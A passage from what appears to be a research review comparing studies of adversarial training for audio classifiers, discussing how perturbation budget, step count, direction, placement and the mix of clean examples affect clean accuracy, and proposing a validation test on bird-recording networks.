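- **Budget.** Heinrich and colleagues found gains at every budget from 0.001 to 0.2. However, their networks did not become robust at the larger budgets, so they may have avoided the cost of robustness by not acquiring much of it. Filter training did lower clean accuracy when the budget was large.
- **Number of steps.** In the speaker recognition study, one-step training cost 12 points of clean accuracy and ten-step training cost two. A one-step attack is therefore not automatically gentler on clean accuracy.
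- **Choice of direction.** *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018) compared FGSM with random perturbations on noisy speech, using the same amount of added data. FGSM reduced word errors by roughly 5%, while random perturbations gave little gain. The adversarial direction clearly mattered there.
- **Where the perturbation applies.** For deepfake speech, F-SAT preserved clean accuracy and waveform training lowered it, though perhaps with poorly matched settings.

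The share of clean examples in training is another possible cause. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues trained only on perturbed examples, while the other three studies in the table also included clean ones. Tsipras and colleagues still found a drop in accuracy on images when they mixed clean examples into each batch, but nobody has isolated the effect of this mix for sound.

*Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting*, a 2021 review, gives another reason to think that conditions matter. It describes a method that adds an adversarial penalty to the loss, and reports that this method outperformed retraining on FGSM examples for distant and noisy speech. Both methods were adversarial, though, so the comparison does not show how either would perform on clean, close speech.

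The most informative next test would be to measure the cmAP of Heinrich and colleagues' existing networks on the 20% of close-up bird recordings they set aside for validation. This would need no new training. If adversarial training lowers performance on these recordings but raises it in the field, the shift from close-up to field recordings explains the gain. If it raises both, the cause is more likely to be scarce data or the perturbed parameters. A fresh set of close-up recordings would be slightly better, because Heinrich and colleagues also used the validation recordings to choose among the five runs.
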